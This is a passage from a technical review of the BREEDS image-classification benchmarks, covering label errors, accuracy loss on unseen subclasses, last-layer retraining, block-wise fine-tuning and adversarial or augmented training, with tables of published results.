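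Some of the worst-labeled classes are in Living-17. Luccioni and Rolnick report that 96% of the "rock crab" images are wrong, as are 92% for "kit fox", 82% for "night snake" and 62% for "mud turtle". All but the night snake are unseen subclasses. Errors this common would invalidate a test of species recognition, but a model in Living-17 only has to name the broad category. The kit fox is a North American species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and the wrong images show young foxes of other species, so "fox" is still the correct answer. The wrong images in the other three classes probably mostly show other kinds of crab, snake and turtle.

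Such errors make the test easier when they mix seen and unseen subclasses. In Living-17, for example, this would happen if some of the "kit foxes" were young Arctic foxes, which are a seen subclass.

Other errors cross superclass boundaries. The class "tiger cat", meant for striped domestic cats, also contains tigers. OpenCLIP labelled 23.8% of the class's training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues accept as an estimate of the true share. "Tiger cat" is one of two seen subclasses of "domestic cat" in Living-17, so about one in eight of the training photographs for "domestic cat" shows a tiger. Images with several objects cause a different problem. One picture that Volkov and colleagues reproduce is labelled "barbershop" but also contains a digital clock. In Non-living-26, barbershops belong to "mercantile establishment" and digital clocks to "timepiece", so a model that answered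 "timepiece" would be marked wrong even though the answer is defensible.

Wrong labels lower both source and target accuracy, so much of their effect cancels out in the gap between the two. They can still widen the gap somewhat, because a model can learn mistakes that recur in its training data. A model trained on tigers labelled "domestic cat" will be marked correct for repeating the error on new "tiger cat" images, but it cannot learn mistakes that occur only in unseen subclasses.

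Volkov and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much label errors affect measured accuracy. They rescored existing models with corrected labels, left out images with no valid class, and accepted any correct label where an image had several. Accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet's own labels, and by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which depend less on those labels. The second figure is probably the better guide to unseen subclasses, because the model has not learned their labelling mistakes either. But it is likely too high, since many corrections concern narrow distinctions, such as between two species of viper, that superclass labels ignore. Even 6 points would be a small part of the gaps on the BREEDS tasks, which are about 29 to 46 points for a ResNet-18.

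Duplicate photographs matter even less. Kisel and colleagues found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images have an exact copy in the training set, always under a different class. A target image could therefore have a copy in the source training data. If the copy has the same superclass label, the image is easy to classify correctly, and if the label is different, the model will probably misclassify it. But this affects at most 1.6% of the validation images, and only when both classes are in the same task.

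Volkov and colleagues have released their labels for the validation images, so researchers could now rescore a BREEDS model on the corrected source and target images and measure directly how much the gap changes. The model would still have learned from the old labels, since the new ones do not cover the training set.

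## How much accuracy is lost on unseen subclasses, and what changes the loss?

When Santurkar and colleagues tested standard networks on the BREEDS tasks in 2020, a ResNet-18 made four to five times as many errors on unseen subclasses as on seen ones. On Living-17, for example, it mislabelled 8% of new pictures of seen subclasses and 42% of pictures of unseen ones. More recent networks trained from scratch lose about as much accuracy on ImageNet photographs, but much less on a large collection of wildlife photographs.

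### The original results

Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks: AlexNet (from 2012), VGG-11, DenseNet-121, and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. Each network started from random weights and trained only on source images with superclass labels, 128 images at a time. Training took 300 passes through the data on the two Entity tasks and 450 on the other two. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, started at 0.1 for the ResNets and DenseNet and at 0.01 for AlexNet and VGG-11. It fell tenfold after a third of the training and again after two thirds.

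The table gives results for two of the networks, with 95% confidence intervals. The last three columns can be calculated from the accuracies and the number of labels.

| Task | Network | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | ResNet-18 | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 1.2 | 29.4 | 68% | 7.7% |
| Entity-13 | ResNet-50 | 91.5 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 1.2 | 29.1 | 68% | 7.7% |
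| Entity-30 | ResNet-18 | 87.9 ± 0.9 | 50.0 ± 1.3 | 37.9 | 57% | 3.3% |
| Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | 89.3 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 38.1 | 57% | 3.3% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-18 | 92.0 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 | 33.8 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 92.4 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 2.4 | 34.2 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-18 | 88.1 ± 1.3 | 41.9 ± 2.0 | 46.2 | 48% | 3.8% |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-50 | 88.1 ± 1.3 | 41.8 ± 1.9 | 46.3 | 47% | 3.8% |

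The networks do far better than guessing on unseen subclasses, so they learned something about each category that carries over. Guessing also has little effect on the comparison, because subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing lowers relative accuracy by only 2 to 3 points.

The intervals are widest on Living-17 because it has the fewest test images. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, the 95% interval extends about

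1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

on either side. With *p* = 0.582 and Living-17's 1,700 target images, this gives 2.3 points. Entity-13 has almost four times as many images, so its interval is about half as wide. The source intervals are narrower than the target ones because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The gap inherits the uncertainty of both accuracies, which for ResNet-18 on Living-17 comes to about 2.7 points either way.

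These intervals do not include the variation between training runs, which produce slightly different networks when they start from different initial weights. In *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift*, Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) repeated the ResNet-18 experiments with the original settings and averaged over three to five runs. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 57.0% on Living-17, from 88.3% to 42.1% on Non-living-26 and from 88.0% to 49.6% on Entity-30. All six figures are within about one percentage point of the 2020 results, so those results were not due to unusual training runs.

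### Newer networks and other datasets

In August 2026, Su and colleagues published a broader set of results. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 again, along with two more recent designs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network from 2022. They trained all five models from scratch on superclass labels, as in BREEDS.

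Besides Living-17 and Non-living-26, they used three datasets with different splits:

- **ImageNet-25** is their rebuilt version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's test with 25 broad types. It has about 489,000 training images of ImageNet-1K classes and, for each superclass, 300 test images of subclasses found only in ImageNet-22K.
- **CIFAR-100** has five subclasses in each superclass, of which Su and colleagues put three in the source and two in the target. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they used just the two smallest networks.
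- **iNaturalist** is a website where people post photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi. Su and colleagues used a 2021 dataset of 10,000 species from the site and took as superclasses the 25 biological orders with more than 100 species. An order is a broad group, such as the beetles. They split the species of each order into halves, with 3,427 seen and 3,427 unseen species in total, and trained on 50 photographs of each seen species.

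In the table, the first number in each cell is source accuracy and the second is target accuracy, both in percent.

| Network | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | ImageNet-25 | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.8 → 53.8 | 75.7 → 39.8 | 80.7 → 51.3 | 72.0 → 37.2 | 68.6 → 61.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 → 61.4 | 84.1 → 46.5 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 75.6 → 62.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 91.0 → 60.7 | – | 76.2 → 63.6 |
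| ViT-B/16 | 79.8 → 42.5 | 63.2 → 30.3 | 84.1 → 50.1 | – | 65.4 → 56.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.4 → 57.3 | 80.9 → 42.9 | 91.3 → 61.3 | – | 79.5 → 69.6 |

The two newer designs lose between 30 and 38 points on the three ImageNet tasks, so better architecture alone has not solved the problem. This is a weak test of the vision transformer, though, because transformers usually need far more training data than these tasks provide. ViT-B/16 was the least accurate network on seen subclasses in three of its four tests. In practice, people nearly always pretrain such networks on much larger collections, but those collections may include the "unseen" subclasses.

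Every figure in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences between networks mean little. For instance, ResNet-50 scored 4.6 points below the smaller ResNet-18 on the unseen subclasses of Living-17, but the two were level in 2020.

The gap on Non-living-26 is also smaller than in the original study. ResNet-18 lost 46 points in 2020 and 38 in 2026. Its source accuracy was 4 points lower in 2026, and its target accuracy was almost 5 points higher. Mukherjee and colleagues had reproduced the original result with the original settings, so the training recipe is a likely cause. Su and colleagues trained for 90 passes instead of 450, lowered the learning rate gradually and set aside about a tenth of the source images to choose the best version of each network. Very long training may fit a network more closely to the subclasses it has seen, but the two studies differ in too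 many ways to confirm this.

The loss also occurs outside ImageNet's photographs. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 lost 40 points. In the icon experiments of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, three networks scored no more than 60% on unseen subclasses but 97% to 98% on new versions of familiar icons, such as a redrawn football.

### Why the loss is smaller on iNaturalist

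The five networks lost only 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, likely in part because each order has an average of 137 seen species, while a superclass in Living-17 has two seen subclasses. When half the species in an order are in the training data, an unseen species will often have close relatives there, perhaps from its own genus.

ImageNet-25 and iNaturalist both have 25 labels, but ResNet-50 lost 30.3 points of accuracy on unseen subclasses in ImageNet-25 and only 12.6 in iNaturalist. Most of this contrast comes from its worse performance on seen species in iNaturalist. Its source accuracy (on seen subclasses) was 91.0% on ImageNet-25 and 76.2% on iNaturalist, a difference of about 15 points. Its target accuracy (on unseen subclasses) was 60.7% and 63.6%, a difference of about 3. Assigning a photograph of a wild organism to its order is hard even when the species is familiar, so the network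 had less accuracy to lose on unseen species.

iNaturalist is perhaps closer to practical use than BREEDS, since a monitoring project will usually have many species of each group in its training data. Someone who wanted to estimate how such a system would handle newly discovered species would do better to start from a loss of about 10 points than from one of 30. Even this may be optimistic. Su and colleagues held out species from a collection of species that people photograph often, and a newly discovered one could be less typical of its order.

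### Source accuracy

Santurkar and colleagues found that networks with higher source accuracy usually kept a larger share of it on unseen subclasses. They drew a line showing where each network would fall if it kept the same share as AlexNet, and the more accurate networks generally lay above it. The trend is hard to see among the three ResNets alone, whose source accuracies on each task are within 1.5 points of one another.

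In the 2026 results on the ImageNet tasks, models with higher source accuracy tended to keep a larger share of it on unseen subclasses. On Living-17, the vision transformer had the lowest source accuracy and kept 53% of it, while ResNet-18 had the highest and kept 68%. The pattern did not hold on iNaturalist, where AlexNet kept 89% of its 68.6% source accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its 76.2%.

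A network can keep a larger share of its accuracy on unseen subclasses and still lose as many points. On ImageNet-25, AlexNet fell from 80.7% on seen subclasses to 51.3% on unseen ones, and ConvNeXt-T fell from 91.3% to 61.3%. ConvNeXt-T kept 67% of its accuracy and AlexNet 64%, but both lost about 30 points. Accuracy on unseen subclasses rose by roughly one point for each point gained on seen ones, which increases the share kept but leaves the gap the same. If this pattern held all the way up, a network that made no errors on seen subclasses would still mislabel about 30% of the pictures of unseen ones.

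Improving a classifier in the ordinary way helps with unseen subclasses but doesn't close the gap, so a user who cares about them is generally better off with the more accurate network. The relationship between source and target accuracy differs on other tasks. Between the vision transformer and ResNet-18, each point of difference in source accuracy corresponded to almost two points of target accuracy on Living-17, but only about 0.8 on Non-living-26. These rates are rough because they come from five networks with one run each.

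### The choice of seen and unseen subclasses

The loss also depends on which subclasses a researcher holds out. Mukherjee and colleagues tested their Living-17 networks on two more sets of unseen subclasses, drawn from other ImageNet classes and some of the original target classes. They kept the two unseen wolves in both sets, for example, because ImageNet has no others. The same networks scored 57.0% on the original target set and 53.5% and 53.0% on the new ones.

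That difference is larger than the interval of 2.3 points around the original result, even though the sets overlap. The published score for Living-17 therefore depends partly on which animals are in its target. However, Mukherjee and colleagues chose the new sets to cover more diverse subclasses, so scores on randomly drawn sets might vary less.

They also built a smaller task with ten superclasses, each with three seen and three unseen subclasses, then swapped the seen and unseen sets. In the table, A and B are these two sets.

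| Subclasses | Accuracy (%) when seen | Accuracy (%) when unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 84.8 | 55.5 |
| Set B | 77.7 | 49.5 |

The usual accuracy gap compares different subclasses. A ResNet-18 trained on set A fell from 84.8% on A to 49.5% on set B, a gap of 35 points, while one trained on B fell from 77.7% on B to 55.5% on A, a gap of 22. Set A is easier whether or not the network has trained on it, which makes training on B appear to produce a much more robust network. Comparing the two networks on the same set removes this difference in difficulty, and the loss from not training on a set is then 29 points for A and 28 for B.

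The figures are only roughly comparable because the unseen test has eight labels instead of ten. Mukherjee and colleagues left out frogs and salamanders, since ImageNet has too few of them to fill both the seen and unseen sets. Their categories are also flawed. For example, the seen "big fish" are sharks, but two of the three unseen ones are whales. Still, the result supports swapping the seen and unseen subclasses, because in a small task a difference in difficulty can change the gap by more than ten points even if the network generalises equally well.

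Santurkar and colleagues compared random splits with "good" ones, where the unseen subclasses have close relatives among the seen ones, and "bad" ones, where they do not. Accuracy on seen subclasses was about the same in all three. Accuracy on unseen subclasses varied considerably and was lowest for the bad splits, as one would expect if a network recognises an unseen subclass by its resemblance to seen ones. Retraining the last layer on images of the unseen subclasses removed most of the difference.

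*Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) also compares good and bad splits of Living-17, but with a different test. Networks were trained on superclass labels, then tested on telling all the unseen subclasses apart, such as polar bears from brown bears, after one labelled example of each. A baseline network identified the right subclass 43.1% of the time with the good split and 36.7% with the bad one. The paper's proposed method raised both figures by about 4 points, so the gap barely changed. Features learned from less similar subclasses are therefore also less useful for telling new subclasses apart. The result does not show how much superclass accuracy would change.

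### Differences between superclasses

When the average loss is 30 or 40 points, the loss for individual superclasses can be much larger or smaller. Santurkar and colleagues found that their networks were about equally accurate on all superclasses when tested on seen subclasses, but the loss on unseen subclasses varied widely between superclasses. They suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that the networks may be more sensitive to a change of subclass in some superclasses.

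Some of the variation is noise. Each superclass in Living-17 has only 100 target images, so an accuracy near 60% is uncertain by almost 10 points either way. Doubtful categories, such as Entity-30's "fruit", must also add to the variation.

Su and colleagues give the accuracy of ResNet-50 for each superclass of ImageNet-25. The table shows ten of the 25.

| Superclass | Seen subclasses | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
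|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 | 5.3 | 90.7 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3 | 19.3 | 69.0 |
| Beverage | 1 | 92.0 | 32.7 | 59.3 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3 | 49.7 | 43.6 |
| Insect | 9 | 97.3 | 66.3 | 31.0 |
| Hoofed animal | 11 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 25.0 |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 13.0 |
| Reptile | 28 | 93.3 | 85.0 | 8.3 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 6.4 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 2.7 |

The network classifies unseen dogs almost as accurately as seen ones, but it correctly labels only about one in twenty unseen big cats, hardly better than guessing among 25 labels. With 300 test images per superclass, this difference is too large to be explained by chance. Seven of the 25 superclasses account for more than half of the total loss.

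The result for big cats is so extreme that the network probably gives them some other label consistently. "Cat" is also one of the 25 labels, and ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains many photographs of tigers, so the network may well have learned to label some big cats "cat". If so, part of this loss comes from the choice of labels and errors in the training data.

The broad categories "bird" and "reptile" lose little accuracy, while the narrow category "bear" has one of the largest losses. In this dataset, performance is clearly related to the number of seen subclasses, and the broad categories have many while the narrow ones have few. ImageNet-1K has four bears, but this version trains on only two. A broad category may be easy to learn from thirty subclasses even if it would be hard to learn from two.

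Losses also differ between categories with the same number of seen subclasses. Vegetables, hoofed animals and fish each have 11, but their losses are 44, 25 and 13 points. Most fish share an obvious body shape, whereas a cauliflower and a cucumber look little alike. In the BREEDS tasks, every superclass has the same number of seen subclasses, so the variation in loss between superclasses must come from the categories, the particular subclasses or chance.

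People who plan to use a classifier can learn more from the result for the category they need than from the average. The ImageNet-25 average would greatly understate the risk for a system that must recognise bears and greatly overstate it for one that must recognise dogs.

### Why the tasks cannot be ranked by their gaps

Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing accuracies across the tasks, because several things change from one task to the next. The original results therefore don't establish that Entity-13 is the easiest task or that Non-living-26 is the hardest.

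The table's number of training images for Entity-30 comes from *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021), which used a version with 157,487 source images. The other numbers follow from the size of the ImageNet classes and Su and colleagues' counts.

| Task | Labels | Seen subclasses per superclass | Training images per superclass | ResNet-18 gap in 2020 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
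| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 | about 12,800 | 29.4 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 | 2,600 | 33.8 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 | about 5,200 | 37.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 | about 2,600 | 46.2 |

Entity-13 has the smallest accuracy gap, even though its superclasses are the broadest and its unseen subclasses should therefore differ most from the seen ones. It also has the fewest labels, the most seen subclasses per superclass and by far the most training images, all of which make the task easier. Such differences between tasks can outweigh the effect of breadth, so the small gap is not evidence that breadth is harmless.

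The number of labels affects the accuracy loss because each additional label is another possible mistake. Suppose a researcher removed "wolf" and "fox" from Living-17. The network could no longer confuse an unseen dog with either of them, so its accuracy on unseen dogs would probably rise, even though those dogs would be no more similar to the seen breeds. Accuracy on seen dogs would change less, because the network rarely mislabels them. A task with fewer labels can therefore have a smaller gap between the two accuracies even if its subclasses are just as unfamiliar. Relative accuracy also depends on the number of labels.

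Living-17 and Non-living-26 are the most similar pair of benchmarks. Both use level 5 of the hierarchy, with two seen subclasses and about 2,600 training images per superclass. In 2020 the accuracy gap was 12 points larger on Non-living-26, and four of the five networks in the 2026 study also lost more accuracy there. The exception, the vision transformer, classified only 63% of seen objects correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

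The published subclass lists suggest that Living-17 and Non-living-26 give different results because man-made objects with the same name can differ greatly in shape and material. In Non-living-26, a network learns "dwelling" from palaces and monasteries, then has to recognise mobile homes and yurts. In Living-17, the seen and unseen grouse are all plump ground birds. But Non-living-26 also has nine more labels, which could account for part of the difference. A researcher could test this by training networks on random sets of 17 of its 26 superclasses, which would equalise the number of labels while leaving the number of images per superclass almost unchanged.

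## Is the fault in the learned features or in the final layer?

When a network labels a polar bear "dog", its features may be too similar for polar bears and dogs, or the features may differ clearly and the final layer may put the boundary between the two labels in the wrong place. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by retraining only the final layer on labelled pictures of the unseen subclasses. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, this restored more than half of the lost accuracy on all four BREEDS tasks. Much of the fault therefore lies in the final layer, but not all of it.

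### Features, scores and boundaries

Let φ(*x*) be the list of features that the earlier layers compute from a picture *x*. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 of them. For each superclass *j*, the final layer has a list of weights *w<sub>j</sub>* of the same length and a constant *b<sub>j</sub>*, which give the score

*w<sub>j</sub>* · φ(*x*) + *b<sub>j</sub>*.

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The network outputs the superclass with the highest score. The boundary between two superclasses lies where their scores are equal. With two features, this boundary is a straight line.

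Suppose a network has two labels, "bear" and "dog", and two features, the darkness of the fur and the roundness of the ears. All the numbers here are invented. Dark fur and round ears both mark the bears in the training data, so many boundaries would fit. Suppose training puts the boundary halfway between the seen bears and the seen dogs, at right angles to the line that joins them. The "bear" score minus the "dog" score is then

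2 × darkness + roundness − 8.

Darkness counts twice as much as roundness because the seen animals differ twice as much in darkness. A positive result means "bear".

| Subclass | Set | Darkness | Roundness | Original result | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American black bear | seen | 5 | 3 | +5 | +1 |
| Pekinese | seen | 1 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Polar bear | unseen | 0 | 3 | −5 | +1 |
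| Great Pyrenees (a white dog) | unseen | 0 | 1 | −7 | −1 |

The final layer gives the polar bear the same output as the Pekinese, so the network labels it "dog". But the polar bear's features differ from those of both dogs. If a researcher refits the final layer to the two unseen animals, its output becomes roundness − 2, which classifies all four animals correctly. If the network computed only darkness, however, the polar bear and the Great Pyrenees would both have the value 0, and no final layer could separate them.

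*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026), a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks, uses the same kind of calculation for two classes. Let β be the direction perpendicular to the boundary and μ the average of some unseen data. The sign of β · μ determines which label those data get. In the example, β is (2, 1) and the polar bear is at (−3, 1) relative to the midpoint between the seen animals, so β · μ = −5 and the label is "dog".

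### Retraining the final layer

Santurkar and colleagues took networks trained on the source and retrained only the last layer on the target's training images, with superclass labels, for 40,000 steps of 128 images each. Living-17 has roughly 44,000 such images, so training went through them more than a hundred times. They tested the networks on other photographs of the same subclasses.

| Task | Network | Target accuracy before (%) | Target accuracy after (%) | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
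|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | ResNet-18 | 61.5 | 76.7 | 52% |
| Entity-13 | ResNet-50 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 58% |
| Entity-30 | ResNet-18 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 61% |
| Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 69% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-18 | 58.2 | 83.4 | 74% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-18 | 41.9 | 73.5 | 68% |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-50 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 75% |

A network that has never trained on polar bears therefore still learns features that contain a lot of information about them. This also helps explain the results for the "good" and "bad" splits, which had similar target accuracy after retraining. Holding out less similar subclasses seems to harm the boundary more than the features.

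ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on unseen subclasses before retraining, but ResNet-50 was 3 to 5 points better afterwards. Networks with similar ordinary target accuracy can therefore differ in what their features contain. Some of ResNet-50's advantage may come from passing four times as many features to its final layer.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate for retraining from 13 values by comparing accuracy on the test images. This makes the retrained accuracies slightly too high, because picking the highest of several results favors those raised by chance. For ResNet-50 on Living-17, the effect would be about 1.4 points if chance affected the 13 results independently. It is probably smaller, since all 13 used the same features and test images. The effect is small compared with the gain of 28 points, but it matters when comparing methods that differ by only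 one or two points.

Networks trained entirely on the target data were still more accurate than those with only the final layer retrained. Because Santurkar and colleagues assigned subclasses to source and target at random, the fully trained networks should be about as accurate on the target as the original networks were on the source. After retraining, ResNet-50 fell short of that estimate by about 6 points on Living-17 and about 12 points on each of the other tasks. A better linear layer might close a little of this gap, but most of it probably remains because the features lack the necessary information or hold it in a form that a linear layer can't use.

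*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), which studies domain generalization, reports a smaller shortfall. A linear classifier fitted to fixed features, using data from both the training and test domains, did almost as well as a whole network trained with access to the test domain. The paper conjectures that existing features may be good enough for many applications. The remaining losses on BREEDS suggest that they are less adequate for new subclasses.

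The retraining experiment measures what the features contain, but it is not a remedy for unseen subclasses. The new final layer was trained on about 1,300 labelled pictures of polar bears, so polar bears are no longer unseen. The final layer cannot be retrained this way for a species that nobody has labelled.

The retraining result also leaves open whether a single boundary would work for seen and unseen subclasses together, as it does in the toy example. The new layer might learn to recognise polar bears from white fur and snow, without using anything they share with black bears. Santurkar and colleagues do not report the retrained networks' accuracy on the source, which would have given some indication. A stricter test would be to retrain the layer on only some of the unseen subclasses and test it on the rest. If retraining on polar bears also improved accuracy on brown bears, the layer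 would have learned something more general about bears.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes small changes to the pixels of each training picture, chosen to make the network fail, and trains the network on the result. A number called ε limits the total size of the changes. The accuracy of such networks rises strongly when the last layer is retrained, so Santurkar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads to features that carry over better to similar data. On Living-17, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the ordinary one.

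The published intervals can show whether such differences exceed the noise. If two accuracies have 95% intervals of ±*a* and ±*b* and their errors are independent, their difference has an interval of about ±√(*a*² + *b*²). For the ResNet-50 on Living-17, this is ±√(1.72² + 1.66²), or ±2.4 points, about twice the observed difference. The table compares target accuracy after retraining for ordinary networks and for networks trained with ε = 0.5.

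| Network | Task | Ordinary (%) | Adversarial (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Entity-13 | 79.3 | 80.1 | +0.8 ± 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Entity-30 | 77.6 | 78.9 | +1.3 ± 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 86.0 | 87.2 | +1.3 ± 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Non-living-26 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.3 ± 2.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Entity-13 | 76.7 | 74.9 | −1.8 ± 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Entity-30 | 73.1 | 71.3 | −1.7 ± 1.6 |
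| ResNet-18 | Living-17 | 83.4 | 83.0 | −0.4 ± 2.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Non-living-26 | 73.5 | 72.4 | −1.1 ± 2.4 |

None of the four gains for ResNet-50 clearly exceeds its interval, although the one on Non-living-26 comes very close. But all four are positive and average 1.4 ± 1.0 points, so there may be a small real benefit. ResNet-18 shows the opposite pattern, with an average loss of 1.2 ± 1.0 points.

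These intervals are approximate. The true intervals for the differences are probably narrower because the networks were tested on the same photographs, but the calculation ignores variation between training runs and the use of test accuracy to choose the learning rate. Either could produce a difference this large. The benefit also mostly disappeared at ε = 1, where ResNet-50 kept an advantage only on Entity-30. The evidence that adversarial training improves the features for unseen subclasses is weak, and for the smaller network the evidence suggests that it makes them worse.

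### Tuning one block at a time

If some of the fault lies in the features, changing an earlier part of the network should help more than changing the last layer. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this on Living-17 and Entity-30 in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They divided a network into blocks of consecutive layers and trained one block at a time on labelled target images, keeping the rest fixed. They used 50 target images per superclass, compared with about 2,600 in the retraining experiment on Living-17.

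For a ResNet-50, tuning a middle block worked best on both tasks. On Living-17, accuracy rose from 80.7% without tuning to 93.2% with the best block, while tuning all layers gave 92.8%. On Entity-30, it rose from 58.6% to 81.2%, while tuning all layers gave 79.3%. The advantage over tuning all layers is within the noise on Living-17 and modest on Entity-30. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, including the subclasses that the benchmarks hold out, which is probably why it did so well on Living-17 before any tuning.

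Lee and colleagues found much larger differences with an image transformer from CLIP, a model pretrained to match web images with text. The table gives its accuracy on the unseen subclasses of Living-17, averaged over three runs.

| Part tuned on target images | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 |
| Block 1 | 75.3 |
| Block 2 | 81.6 |
| Block 3 | 86.1 |
| Block 4 | 82.9 |
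| Last layer | 72.6 |
| All layers | 77.3 |

Tuning the third of four blocks added more than 20 points, while tuning the last layer added 7. In the retraining experiment, retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 added 28 points, but the two experiments used different networks and very different numbers of target images, so the gains are not directly comparable. The shortage of images can't fully explain why tuning the last layer helped less than tuning block 3, since both used the same 850 images.

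Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that the fault need not lie in block 3, because tuning an earlier block can also make up for a fault in the last layer. They added noise to the weights of one part of a smaller ResNet with three blocks, then tuned each part in turn. When the noise was in the last layer, tuning the third block worked just as well as tuning the last layer itself (92.0% and 91.8% accuracy). The last layer often can't make up for a fault in an earlier block. When the noise was in the third block, tuning the last layer reached only 62.0%, while tuning the third block restored accuracy to 92.1%.

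For the CLIP network, the poor result from tuning the last layer is better evidence than the good result from block 3. It suggests that the features needed to change, but doesn't show exactly where. This is consistent with the retraining experiment, in which a new final layer helped but was not enough. The studies differ, however, on how much of the fault lies in each part. For networks trained from scratch, the retraining experiment is better evidence.

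*GeneralizeFormer* (2025), a method that generates new weights for a network at test time, also makes its clearest changes in the middle layers on Living-17. That fits the results of Lee and colleagues, but one method's changes do not show that those layers need to change.

Tuning all the layers of the CLIP network gave worse results than tuning only block 3. Lee and colleagues explain that with few target images, tuning more layers than necessary can make a network fit those images too closely and lose useful information from earlier training. They expect tuning more layers to help when target data are plentiful. This is consistent with the BREEDS result that networks trained entirely on the full target data did best.

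### Information in earlier layers

Retraining the last layer can use only the features that reach it, and later layers may have discarded information that earlier ones held. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this by attaching a linear classifier to the features of an earlier layer. When labelled target images were available, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat last-layer retraining by 16.8 points on a set of coloured digits and by 1.6 to 6.3 points on three other datasets. For vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

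None of these datasets holds out subclasses, so the results cannot tell us how much BREEDS networks would gain. Still, they show that a poor result from last-layer retraining need not mean that the whole network lacks the information. Uselis and Oh also found gains when they fitted the classifier only to source images, although they used some labelled target images to choose the layer, which the strict rules for unseen subclasses would not allow.

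*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found a related pattern in pretrained vision transformers. The more the new data differed from the pretraining data, the worse the final layers did compared with the intermediate ones. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the final layers were best again after fine-tuning on the new data. How much information the final layers lose therefore depends on what they were trained to do.

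*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) links this loss to compression. In its experiments, the later layers squeezed the features into fewer independent directions, which made linear classifiers for new classes less accurate. Networks trained on more classes compressed their features later and less. This may matter for BREEDS, where a network learns only 13 to 30 broad labels. A network trained to label both sloth bears and black bears as "bear" can discard the differences between them, along with features that might have helped it recognise a polar bear.

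## Does training on noisy, perturbed or restyled images narrow the gap?

A network that learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears can do well in training by relying on dark fur. If the training method made such features unreliable, the network would have to use others, which might work better on polar bears. Santurkar and colleagues tested four methods that might have this effect: adversarial training, random erasing, Gaussian noise and stylised images. None came close to closing the gap. Adversarial training and random erasing changed relative accuracy by less than 2.5 points in either direction. Gaussian noise and stylised images made the networks much worse on both seen and unseen subclasses.

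Training on altered images narrows the gap only if it weakens a feature that fails on unseen subclasses and the feature that replaces it works better on them. It can also widen the gap, for example if a network stops using feather texture, which nearly all birds share.

### The four methods

Adversarial training, which alters each training picture to make the network fail, has the objective

min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

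Here *x* is a picture, *y* its superclass label, *f*<sub>θ</sub> the network with weights θ, and *L* the loss, which is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. E is the average over the training data. The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The length ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values.

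Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the usual approach is projected gradient descent. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this as changing the input repeatedly while keeping it within distance ε of the original. For ε = 0.5, Santurkar and colleagues took three steps of length 0.4, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever the total change exceeded 0.5, they scaled it back to that limit. For ε = 1.0, the steps had length 0.8.

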